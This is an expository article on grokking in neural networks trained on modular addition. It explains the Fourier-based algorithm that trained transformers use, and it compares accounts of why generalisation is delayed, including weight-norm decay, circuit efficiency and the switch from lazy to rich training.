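# Grokking on modular arithmetic: memorisation, Fourier features and how weight norm sets the delay

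## Modular addition and the delay before generalisation

In grokking, a neural network gets its training examples right early on but starts to get unseen examples right only much later, sometimes after a thousand times as many training steps. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported that this sometimes happens on small arithmetic tables, with the improvement coming very late and rather suddenly. Few practitioners would expect more training to help at that stage, because a network that fits its training data and fails on new data has normally overfitted, meaning that it has learned the particular examples and missed the rule. Much of the research since then has used one of those tables, addition modulo a prime number, because it takes little compute and its rule is simple enough to look for inside the trained network.

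### The task

Addition modulo p works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 and subtracts p if the total is p or more. For p = 5, 3 + 4 is 7, so (3 + 4) mod 5 = 7 − 5 = 2. There are p² ordered pairs (a, b), so the full table for p = 5 has 25 entries. The experimenter picks a random part of the table for training and keeps the rest for testing. In the table below, the network would train on 14 entries and be tested on the 11 shown as question marks.

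| a \ b | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | 3 | ? |
| **1** | ? | 2 | ? | 4 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | ? | 4 | ? | 1 |
| **3** | ? | 4 | 0 | ? | ? |
| **4** | 4 | 0 | ? | 2 | ? |

The experiments use larger primes, often 97 or 113, which give tables of 9,409 and 12,769 entries. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so at the start of training "5" is no closer to "6" than to "80". A network that had only memorised its training entries would have to guess the rest, and with p = 97 it would be right about once in 97 tries.

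### The network

The usual model is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design behind large language models. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) used a version that later work has largely kept. The input consists of three symbols, which are a, b and an equals sign. An embedding table turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer then copies information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. It has four "heads", each of which separately computes how much to copy from each position. The result passes through a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Each of its 512 units computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. A final matrix converts the result into p scores, called logits, one for each possible answer.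 The network's answer is the one with the highest score.

All the numbers in these tables and matrices are the network's weights, a little over 220,000 at these sizes. They start out random and training adjusts them. The trained weights can encode a list of stored answers instead of a method for addition, so Nanda and colleagues had to examine the internal workings of a trained network to establish that it was adding. It did so by treating the input numbers as angles on circles.

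### Loss, weight norm and weight decay

The network converts its scores z into probabilities, giving answer c the probability e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all p answers. The cross-entropy loss measures the error on one example as −log of the probability given to the correct answer. For p = 97, the loss is log 97, about 4.6, when the probability is spread evenly, and about 0.01 when the correct answer gets 99%. Training loss is the average over the training pairs, and test loss is the average over the pairs kept back.

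This loss never quite reaches zero. Once the correct answer has the highest score on every training pair, doubling all the scores moves the correct answer's probability closer to 1 and lowers the loss further. Larger weights generally produce larger scores, so reducing the training loss tends to increase the weights even after the network has stopped making mistakes.

The weight norm measures how large they have grown. Put all the weights in one long vector θ; its length, ‖θ‖ = √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …), is the norm, and V = ‖θ‖² is the squared norm. Weight decay pushes against growth by shrinking every weight by a fixed fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, usually called SGD (stochastic gradient descent) because it estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples, one step with weight decay is

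θ_new = (1 − ηλ) θ − η ∇L(θ).

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the weight decay, and ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. At the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay shrinks each weight by a thousandth of its value per step. If the gradient were zero, the norm would halve about every 690 steps and the squared norm about every 350.

Most grokking experiments use AdamW rather than SGD. SGD moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a tiny gradient barely moves. AdamW is based on Adam, an older method that keeps two running averages for each weight, m for its recent gradients and v for their squares, and moves the weight by about η·m/√v. Dividing by √v cancels the size of the gradient, so a weight whose gradient keeps pointing the same way moves by roughly η per step, whether the gradient is large or tiny.

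The W stands for weight decay. The common software had implemented decay by adding a penalty on the squared norm to the loss, and for SGD this is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. For Adam it isn't, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out. The division by √v also hits the penalty, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW takes the shrinkage out of the gradient and applies it separately, by the same fraction to every weight. (Loshchilov and Hutter wrote that fraction as λ alone. Grokking papers use ηλ, and they have to, since at λ = 1 the original formula would erase the weights at every step.)

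Whether there is any delay can depend on the optimiser. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained the same small transformer with AdamW and with SGD, at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. With AdamW, all five runs memorised the training pairs and later generalised. With SGD, none of the ten runs even memorised them, and the squared norm fell almost to zero. This is unsurprising given the size of the updates. Decay shrinks a weight of 0.1 by 0.0001 per step. Adam's gradient step can add up to about 0.001, ten times as much. SGD adds only 0.001 times the gradient, so the gradient on that weight would have to stay at 0.1 to offset the decay, which is large for an average loss spread over 220,000 weights. The comparison covers only one learning rate and very strong decay, so it doesn't show what SGD would do with a smaller λ.

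### The discovery in 2022

MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) describes how the finding came about. Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, at OpenAI, wanted to know how many sums a model had to see before it could add any two numbers. Their models memorised the sums but failed on new ones. Then Burda and Edwards accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours.

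Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a dozen operations, including addition, subtraction and division modulo 97 and the composition of permutations of five objects. Their best-known run used half the division table for training. Training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up with training accuracy.

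The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network was trained on. On the permutation task, with 25 to 30% of the table used for training, removing one percentage point of data raised the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. At that rate, removing five points makes it five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set barely changed, staying between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and, if anything, falling slightly as the data shrank. With plenty of data, the training and test curves rose nearly together, so long delays occur when the data are only just sufficient. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, later found a fairly sharp lower limit on sufficient data in a toy model of ordinary addition with the numbers 0 to 9. Below about 40% of the pairs, the training examples usually did not determine a single orderly arrangement of the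 symbols.

Weight decay had the largest effect of anything Power and colleagues tried. They compared it with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), added noise and different learning rates, giving each variant 100,000 steps on the permutation task. Weight decay more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. Pulling the weights back towards their random starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. They concluded that a preference for weights near zero explains only part of the benefit, which any explanation based on the weight norm has to take into account.

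Power and colleagues report in their appendix that they used Adam with no weight decay for the division run, to bring out how late generalisation can begin. So the most famous picture of grokking comes from a network whose weights were not being explicitly shrunk. Nanda and colleagues, however, found no grokking without some form of regularisation, meaning pressures such as weight decay that favour simpler or smaller solutions. The two results may not conflict, because Nanda and colleagues' main runs lasted 40,000 steps, and the division run had shown almost no generalisation by then either.

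By contrast, the networks fitted the training set easily. When Power and colleagues replaced the answers to up to 3,000 training equations with wrong ones, every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, and the time this took did not change much. The networks have far more capacity than they need to memorise their examples, so it is odd that they generalise at all.

### One run from start to finish

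Memorisation time, T_mem, is the first step at which training accuracy passes a threshold, usually 99%. Grokking time, T_grok, is the first step at which test accuracy passes a threshold. The delay, or grokking gap, is T_grok − T_mem. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* uses a test threshold of 99%, while *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from an overlapping group, uses 90%. Test accuracy rises steeply once it starts to improve, so this difference in threshold usually changes the gap by only a small fraction.

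A run from the earlier of those two papers shows the usual sequence. The task is addition modulo 97, with half the table, about 4,700 pairs, used for training. The network is the one-layer transformer, trained using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1. Each step uses a batch of 512 pairs, so a pass through the training set takes about nine steps.

By step 800, after about 87 passes through the data, training accuracy has reached 99% and the squared norm of the weights has grown to 3,891. In the follow-up paper, which mostly uses a simpler network without attention, the norm also rises during memorisation and falls afterwards, peaking near step 340 in one run. The transformer's accuracy on the test pairs is still far below the threshold. Training accuracy can barely rise over the next thousand steps, so on its own it would give no reason to continue training.

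Test accuracy passes 99% at step 1,800, so the gap is 1,000 steps, give or take 200, because accuracy was measured only every 200 steps. Nine other runs with the same settings and different random seeds had gaps between 800 and 1,400 steps.

Meanwhile, the squared weight norm falls from 3,891 at memorisation to around 300 across the ten runs, and the size of a typical weight falls from about 0.13 to about 0.04. The norm was probably still falling when the network began to generalise, since a thousand steps of weight decay alone would only reduce the squared norm to about 530. It therefore matters whether a claim about the norm refers to its value when generalisation begins or to its final value.

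A gap of 1,000 steps is short for grokking. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30% of the table for p = 113 and saw generalisation after around 10,000 steps, while the division run took nearly a million. These delays differ by a factor of up to a thousand, even though the networks are similar in size and the tasks are closely related.

An explanation of grokking must cover both why the network changes its solution and what determines how long the change takes. By step 800 the network answers practically every training pair correctly, and the test pairs play no part in training, so something other than its mistakes must drive the change. The change can take 1,000 steps in one experiment and a million in another.

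Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed the norm account in *Omnigrok*, and Truong, Truong and colleagues turned it into a formula. According to this account, memorising takes large weights, the general rule can work with smaller ones, and the delay is the time weight decay needs to shrink the weights from the larger size to the smaller. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) defend a recent version of the feature-formation account in *Two Speeds of Learning*. They argue that the network builds useful internal features slowly from early in training while its final layer fits the training examples much faster, so the delay is the time the features need to catch up.

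## The memorising solution and the Fourier solution

The norm account assumes that a network can fit the same training pairs in two different ways. Both are interpolating solutions, meaning settings of the weights that fit every training example. A memorising solution fits the examples without computing the rule. A Fourier solution represents numbers as angles on circles and adds the angles, which gives the right answer for every pair in the table. The account also assumes that the memorising solution has the larger weight norm. The two norms are hard to compare because researchers have analysed the Fourier solution in detail but still don't know how the memorising one works.

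### Adding numbers as angles

Each number a gets the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers 0 to p − 1 sit in order around a circle, as on a clock face. With k = 2, neighbouring numbers are two places apart, and in general they are k places apart. Because p is prime, no two numbers share a place for any k from 1 to p − 1. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because subtracting p from the sum turns the angle back by k full turns, which leaves it at the same place on the circle.

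Nanda and colleagues found that their transformer adds in this way. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine. Writing w for 2πk/p, the calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding table turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention layer and the MLP multiply these to get the cosine and sine of the sum: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
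3. The output matrix gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer, since the angle is then a whole number of turns. The last step is just a weighted sum, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that the output matrix can store as weights.

Take 3 + 4 modulo 5 with k = 1, so that each unit is worth 72°. The number 3 sits at 216°, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588. The number 4 sits at 288°, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The cosine of the sum is (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809, and the sine is (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588. Those belong to the angle 144°, which is the place of the number 2. The five scores are:

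| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(144° − 72°c) | −0.809 | 0.309 | **1** | 0.309 | −0.809 |

The right answer wins by 0.69. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the network has seen 3 + 4 before.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

One frequency separates the answers well when p = 5, but hardly at all when p = 113. The places on the circle are then only 3.2° apart, and the nearest wrong answer scores cos(3.2°) = 0.9985. Choosing a different k only changes which wrong answer comes second. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn.

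Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so adding their scores mostly separates the right answer from the wrong ones. An answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16, scores 2.59.

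This difference affects how large the weights must be. To give the right answer a probability of 99%, the network would have to multiply its cosine by about 3,400 if it used one frequency, but each cosine by only about 3 if it used the five frequencies together.

The number of frequencies varies with the run and the architecture. Nanda and colleagues found three or four in the other four runs with the same settings, and each run used its own set. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which reviews this work, notes that one-layer MLPs use every available frequency, about p/2 of them, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. So the Fourier solution is a family of solutions that can have different norms.

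### How a network multiplies

A layer of a network mostly adds, so it isn't obvious how a network computes the products in the second step. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights that produce them with a single hidden layer whose units square their input. A unit of frequency k receives cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂), where φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed offsets. The square of this sum includes twice the product of the two cosines, which contains the wave cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). The square also contains unwanted waves, such as one in a − b.

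The output weight for answer c is cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ set to φ₁ + φ₂. The offsets then cancel in the useful term of each unit's output, leaving a multiple of cos(w(a + b − c)), and these terms add up across units. All the other terms keep a random offset and average out to almost nothing over many units. When Gromov trained such networks from random weights, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered around zero, so the trained networks had nearly the same construction.

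The transformer has no squaring units, but an attention head multiplies because it scales the value it copies by its attention weight. In two of the four heads that Nanda and colleagues examined, the attention weight and the copied value are waves of the same frequency. The MLP does much of the remaining multiplication. Of its 512 units, 433 behave almost like second-degree polynomials in the sine and cosine of a single frequency.

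### Evidence that the network really works this way

Nanda and colleagues checked whether the network depends on the waves in its weights, since these could be a side effect of training. They could reproduce the matrix that turns MLP outputs into scores from just ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, with an error below 0.55% of the matrix's size. The MLP output along those directions closely matches the identities. For k = 14, for example, it is 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), and the identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size.

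The researchers then removed parts of the calculation, which is called ablation. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP output halved the test loss. Removing only those ten raised it from about 0.0000002 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. The other four runs behaved the same way when the researchers deleted frequencies from the final scores. Deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the others reduced it to less than a third of its previous value. The reduction is the more telling result, because deleting about 95% of the frequencies should have hurt the network if it was also using another method.

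The same paper reports that every model trained with weight decay that generalised used some version of this algorithm, including two-layer transformers and networks for p = 53 and p = 109. Models trained with dropout matched the algorithm less closely, because their embedding tables did not concentrate on a few frequencies.

### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could go back through saved copies of the network and measure how much of it was present at each stage. They used two quantities, which they call progress measures:

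- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores. It falls as the Fourier solution becomes good enough to work alone.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the *training* pairs when the key frequencies are missing. A memorising solution should spread over all frequencies and hardly notice the loss of five, so a rise means that the network has come to rely on the Fourier solution even for pairs it had memorised.

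In the main run each step used the whole training set, and the measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high | – |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall | falls smoothly |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | low | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling | falls sharply |

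For 8,000 steps in the middle phase, the network gradually replaces the memorising solution with the Fourier solution, but the accuracy curves show no sign of this change. The Fourier solution is largely in place before test accuracy jumps. Until the leftover memorising solution shrinks away, it holds test accuracy back by adding wrong scores on unseen pairs.

Nanda and colleagues attribute both later phases to weight decay. The weight norm falls while the circuit forms, which fits this explanation, but the circuit's formation could also be what lowers the norm. Their better evidence is a run without weight decay, in which excluded loss never rose, so the network apparently never began to build the circuit. The measures can't be used for forecasting as they stand, because computing them requires the frequencies that the finished network uses. All five runs had memorised the data by about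 step 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times, and Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will come.

### Other modular operations

The algorithm also works for some other operation tables. Gromov points out that any rule of the form f(a) + g(b) modulo p only requires relabelling the inputs, so a² + b² is no harder to represent than a + b.

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (Furuta et al., 2024) extended the Fourier analysis to transformers that had grokked other operations, including polynomials. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gave explicit weights for multiplication and for sums of many terms, and found similar weights in trained networks. But the multiplication weights used all the frequencies. Results like these made multiplication look like an exception and suggested a different, less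 readable algorithm.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent difference to the order in which the analysis puts the numbers. Modulo p, every number from 1 to p − 1 is a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, modulo 5 with g = 2, the number 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵. The powers of 2 repeat every four exponents, so 2⁵ equals 2¹, and the answer is 2. Ordering the numbers by exponent before looking for waves shows that the trained transformer again uses only a few frequencies, this time to add exponents modulo p − 1.

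Not every table has such a solution. A table of random entries has no rule to find. Gromov also mentions a polynomial, a³ + ab² + b, on which neither transformers nor MLPs generalised even when trained on more than 90% of the table.

### Why memorising should take larger weights

A Fourier solution already covers every pair, so it doesn't need to change when a training example is added, whereas a memorising solution has to store the new example. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives an explicit lookup table that shows one way to do this. It uses the same kind of squaring network as Gromov's construction and assigns two units to each pair (a, b). One unit squares the sum of two signals, "the first number is a" and "the second number is b", and the other squares their difference. Subtracting the second square from the first and dividing by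 four gives 1 if both signals are on and 0 otherwise, and the network adds this result to the score of the stored answer. For p = 113, the full lookup table needs 25,538 units, compared with 448 for the paper's Fourier construction.

Trained networks presumably memorise more economically, so we need a measure that doesn't depend on how they do it. We also can't compare norms alone, because either solution can always lower the loss further by growing its weights, so neither has a fixed norm. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) therefore compare the *efficiency* of circuits, the parts of the network that each carry out one method. A circuit's efficiency is how large a score it produces for a given weight norm. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit because that circuit can reach the same training loss with smaller weights.

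In the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking, a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalising circuit's efficiency stays the same. With only a handful of examples, the memorising circuit should be more efficient. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it the generalising circuit is more efficient.

Efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay. Varma and colleagues built a small simulation with two ready-made circuits whose strengths training could adjust. It showed grokking when the generalising circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made the generalising circuit less efficient, it never grew. When they let both circuits grow at the same speed, test loss fell with training loss, without a delay. So the theory explains the delay only if the Fourier solution is slow to form. The paper lists the reason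 for this slowness as an open question, and the rival account starts there.

### Testing the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues first measured efficiency directly, in one-layer transformers with p = 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which could only be memorised. For networks that only generalised, they trained on large parts of the table and kept the runs in which over 95% of the output came from Fourier waves. The norm needed for a given score grew with the number of training examples in the memorising networks, but not in the generalising ones.

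This is the most direct evidence for the norm ordering, but it may exaggerate the weight norm that memorising needs. In real addition, a + b and b + a have the same answer, so a memorising circuit can save weights by storing it once. Random answers don't allow that. The results also varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks did better than the generalising ones.

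The theory also predicts an effect that Varma and colleagues call *ungrokking*. If a network has already learned to add, and training continues on a set below the critical size, the network should go back to memorising, because memorising now requires a smaller weight norm. They trained networks on the full table and then on subsets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the network already answered every remaining example correctly. The size at which this happened was the same for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this, since weight decay affects how strongly training favours the circuit with the smaller norm, but not which circuit that is.

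One result from Nanda and colleagues seems to conflict with the prediction. With p = 53 and 30% of the table used for training, their networks never generalised at weight decay λ = 1 but did at λ = 5. The λ = 1 runs may have been too short, because the prediction concerns the solution training eventually reaches, and weaker decay also slows the change.

Near the critical dataset size, a network might settle into a mixture of the two circuits. The theory allows this outcome, called *semi-grokking*, but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 pairs, and at least six ended with partial generalisation. One network trained on 1,532 pairs stayed at about 55% test accuracy for ten million steps. Then its weight norm dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%, perhaps because the network had learned a more efficient set of frequencies.

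Six runs out of 200 is weak evidence, and the critical size depended on the starting point. A network starting from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach about 70% test accuracy, while one that had already generalised kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size an oversimplified concept for this reason. Ungrokking is still hard to explain without something like efficiency, because the smaller training set is consistent with what the network has already learned.

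The theory covers only training with weight decay, which the paper names as its biggest limitation. Gromov's networks grokked under plain gradient descent without regularisation, and their weight norms began to grow as they started to generalise. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. Gromov also used a squared-error loss, which stops falling once scores reach their targets, so norms from those runs are not directly comparable with norms under cross-entropy.

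### What is proved about the two norms

Morwani and colleagues prove the strongest theorem, which concerns the *margin*. This is the gap between the correct answer's score and the highest wrong score, measured on the example where the gap is smallest, for weights of total size 1. A solution with a larger margin needs smaller weights to reach the same gap. For one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units, the largest possible margin on the full addition table is √(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1)). Every network that attains this margin uses all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and each of its units has a single frequency and offsets that satisfy Gromov's condition.

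They note that their lookup table has a smaller margin but don't say how much smaller. It is easy to work out. The theorem measures size by adding up the cubes of the units' norms. To get a gap of 1 with p = 113, the best Fourier network needs a total of about 4,400. The lookup table needs about 2.6 for each stored pair, even after balancing the weights within each unit, or about 33,000 for the full table. Below roughly 1,700 stored pairs the lookup table would be the cheaper of the two, which gives a critical dataset size in miniature. (The number happens to fall in the range that Varma and colleagues tested. Since the network and the norm are both different, and better ways of memorising probably exist, this is likely a coincidence.)

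The theorem's conditions limit how far it supports the norm account. It uses a norm based on a sum of cubes, whereas weight decay shrinks the ordinary squared norm. It assumes training on the complete table, so there are no unseen pairs. It describes the best solution in the limit of very weak regularisation, but doesn't show that training reaches it or how long that would take. In experiments with p = 71, networks of this kind did approach the predicted margin. A network with ordinary ReLU units and a penalty on the ordinary norm came close to the same pattern, with about 90% of a typical unit's strength in one frequency.

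In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi and colleagues (2024) prove an error bound for training on part of the table. If a network with h hidden units fits n random training pairs with margin γ and weights of size r, its error on the full table is, with high probability, at most of order √(p/n) · (h²r³/γ)^(1/3), ignoring logarithms. Small weights and a large margin therefore guarantee generalisation once n is large enough compared with p. It follows that a network that fits the training pairs but fails on the rest must have large weights relative to its margin, and the more pairs it has memorised, the larger those weights must be. This is close to what the norm account requires, but the constants are so large that the bound gives no useful number for tables of this size.

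The two March 2026 papers that develop the delay formula make more specific claims, which contradict each other. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Truong and Truong, 2026) states that the squared norm is Θ(p) for memorising solutions and Θ(K) for Fourier solutions, where K is the number of frequencies and Θ means "grows in proportion to". *The Norm-Separation Delay Law* (Truong et al., 2026) states that both squared norms are Θ(p), with a larger constant for memorising solutions.

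The choice affects what the norm account predicts. If the first version is right and K stays the same, the ratio of the two squared norms grows with p. Going from p = 53 to p = 401 would multiply it by 7.6, and weight decay alone would need about 1,000 more steps to cover the difference at η = 0.001 and λ = 1. In the second version the ratio doesn't depend on p, so a larger table wouldn't lengthen the delay.

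Truong and Truong do not prove their version. It would make sense for a model whose weights multiply ready-made waves, since such a model would need only a few weights per frequency. A transformer has to build the waves itself, with a row of the embedding table for each of the p numbers, so its norm should grow with p unless the rows shrink to compensate. A Θ(K) norm is therefore implausible for the networks in these experiments.

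The Θ(p) version has a derivation, but it relies on an extra assumption about the network. It also bounds the ratio below only by a positive constant, which shows that the memorising norm is larger only if that constant is greater than 1. A separate lemma in the same paper shows that any interpolating solution has a squared norm of at least order K. This bound applies to both kinds of solution, so it doesn't determine which has the larger norm.

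Truong and Truong define the memorising solution as having the higher norm. At one point they reverse this ordering, arguing that training reaches the memorising solution first because its norm is lower. Both papers also define their solutions as weights with exactly zero training loss, but cross-entropy loss is never exactly zero at a finite norm. The evidence for the ordering comes from measurements, including ratios of 7.5 to 28.5 between the squared norms in the delay-law experiments.

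## The norm account: weight decay moves the network from one solution to the other

The norm account has to explain how weight decay, which only shrinks the weights, can turn a memorising solution into one that adds.

### Training and test loss at each weight norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark measured how a network's final training and test losses depend on its weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights to the chosen norm after every step. Plotted against the norm, training loss forms an L, falling and then staying near zero. Test loss forms a U, rising again at large norms because many of the solutions that fit the training data there fail on new data. Both shapes appeared for several kinds of data, including addition modulo 113 with a one-layer transformer. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark regard the U as common but not universal.

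A network that starts with a norm w₀ larger than w_c, the norm at the bottom of the U, is quickly taken by the gradient to a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay λ shrinks the norm roughly as w₀e^(−λt), so it reaches w_c after a time of about ln(w₀/w_c)/λ. Halving λ doubles this delay, and without weight decay the network stays at the first solution.

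They tested this by training one small network to imitate another from 100 examples. When the imitating network started with weights half their usual size, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay, λ. When it started with weights twice their usual size, it failed to generalise within 100,000 steps at λ = 0, generalised slowly at λ = 0.03 and faster at λ = 1. The time it took to generalise was inversely proportional to λ, while the time it took to fit the training examples did not depend on λ.

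Networks grok modular arithmetic from ordinary starting weights, so the account also has to explain why those weights would be too large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute this to the embedding table. While the embeddings are disorderly, the rest of the network has to learn roughly p² separate cases, which takes large weights. Once the embeddings are orderly, it has only about p cases to learn, so starting weights that suited the disorderly embeddings are too large. In their transformer run, the norm peaked during memorisation and ended below its starting value.

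They traced the path between the two solutions in a toy model of ordinary addition. At large norms the training loss is close to zero however disorderly the embeddings are, so only weight decay acts. Once the norm is too small for disorderly embeddings to fit the data, the training loss starts to rise and its gradient favours more orderly ones. The network then drifts along this boundary, pulled one way by decay and the other by the gradient, until the embeddings are in order. So weight decay leads to the rule only indirectly, by bringing the network to a norm at which the training data favour it. The boundary led to the orderly solution with 45 or 55 training pairs but not with 25 or 35, which would explain why networks never grok on too little data.

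The value w_c has not held up as a threshold. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong and colleagues found that networks generalise at whatever norm the experimenter fixes, and w_c is just the norm that freely trained networks have usually reached by the time they generalise.

### Fitting the same data with different weights

Shrinking the weights can't by itself turn wrong answers into right ones. In many networks, including simple MLPs with ReLU units, multiplying every weight by c multiplies every score by the same power of c, so the highest score stays the highest. The weights must therefore also change direction. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, used this to criticise the idea of a good range of norms, since such a network can represent the same classifiers at every norm.

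*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates how this can happen with a two-weight model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, 1 + 1 = 2. Both inputs are 1, so each gradient step adds the same amount to both weights. Starting from (−1, 1), these steps move the weights to (0, 2), which fits the example. Any other pair of weights that sums to 2 would also fit, so the data determine the sum of the weights but not their difference. Gradient steps leave the difference unchanged, while weight decay multiplies it by 1 − ηλ at every step.

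| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Squared norm | Answer to 1 + 1 (training) | Answer to 3 + 5 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1), start | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| (0.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 9 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The model answers the training example correctly from the second row onwards, while its weights shrink and turn by 45 degrees. (Decay also pulls the sum slightly below 2. With Musat's loss the sum settles at 4/(2 + λ), which is 1.99 for λ = 0.01 and 1.82 for λ = 0.2. Weaker decay gives a better fit but takes longer to generalise.)

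### The switch from lazy to rich training

Lyu and colleagues proved that a sudden change of solution occurs in networks that start with very large weights. They multiply ordinary starting weights by a large number α and make the initial output zero. Training is lazy at first, meaning the network fits the data while its internal features barely change. During this phase, the network behaves like a kernel predictor, a linear model built on fixed features that depend only on the starting weights.

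Large weights make this possible because they amplify small changes. In a two-layer network the output grows with the square of the weights, so a slight turn of the weight vector has about 10,000 times the effect at α = 100 that it has at α = 1. Weight decay reduces this amplification as it shrinks the weights. After a time (ln α)/λ the weights have reached ordinary size, and the network can keep fitting the data only if the weight vector turns a long way, which means learning new features. This process, called rich training, leads towards the solution with the largest margin or, with squared-error loss, the smallest norm.

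The theorem also explains why the change is sudden. For any fraction c, however small, and a large enough α, the network is still a kernel predictor at time (1 − c)(ln α)/λ. By time (1 + c)(ln α)/λ, it has come close to a point that meets the KKT conditions, the standard first-order test for a constrained optimum. Such a point need not be the best solution overall.

In an experiment on addition modulo 97, Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with plain gradient descent at η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001. The network fitted the training pairs within a million steps and generalised after roughly ten million. At these settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their size, so the delay is about as long as one would expect from the norm account. Larger starting weights or weaker decay lengthened the delay. Without decay, the network still generalised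 eventually, but gradually.

Whether the later solution generalises better than the earlier one depends on the task. In one example from Lyu and colleagues, the inputs had 100,000 entries, of which only three affected the answer, and there were 256 training examples. The early solution used all the entries and failed on new data, while the later one concentrated on a few and reached 100% test accuracy. In another example, the true rule used many entries. Test accuracy started at 100% and then fell to nearly 50%, no better than guessing, which Lyu and colleagues call "misgrokking". Weight decay drives the change in both cases. To explain why the later solution generalises better on modular addition, the norm account relies on the argument of Varma and colleagues that a general rule needs less weight than a long list of stored answers.

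The formula (ln α)/λ only approximates the time of the switch outside the limit of large α. In a third example, the network was trained on 5% of the entries in an ordinary 97 × 97 multiplication table. It fitted those entries in about ten steps but at first predicted zero for all the others. Test loss dropped after around a million steps, whereas the formula gives 230,000 for these settings.

### Moving along the set of fitted solutions

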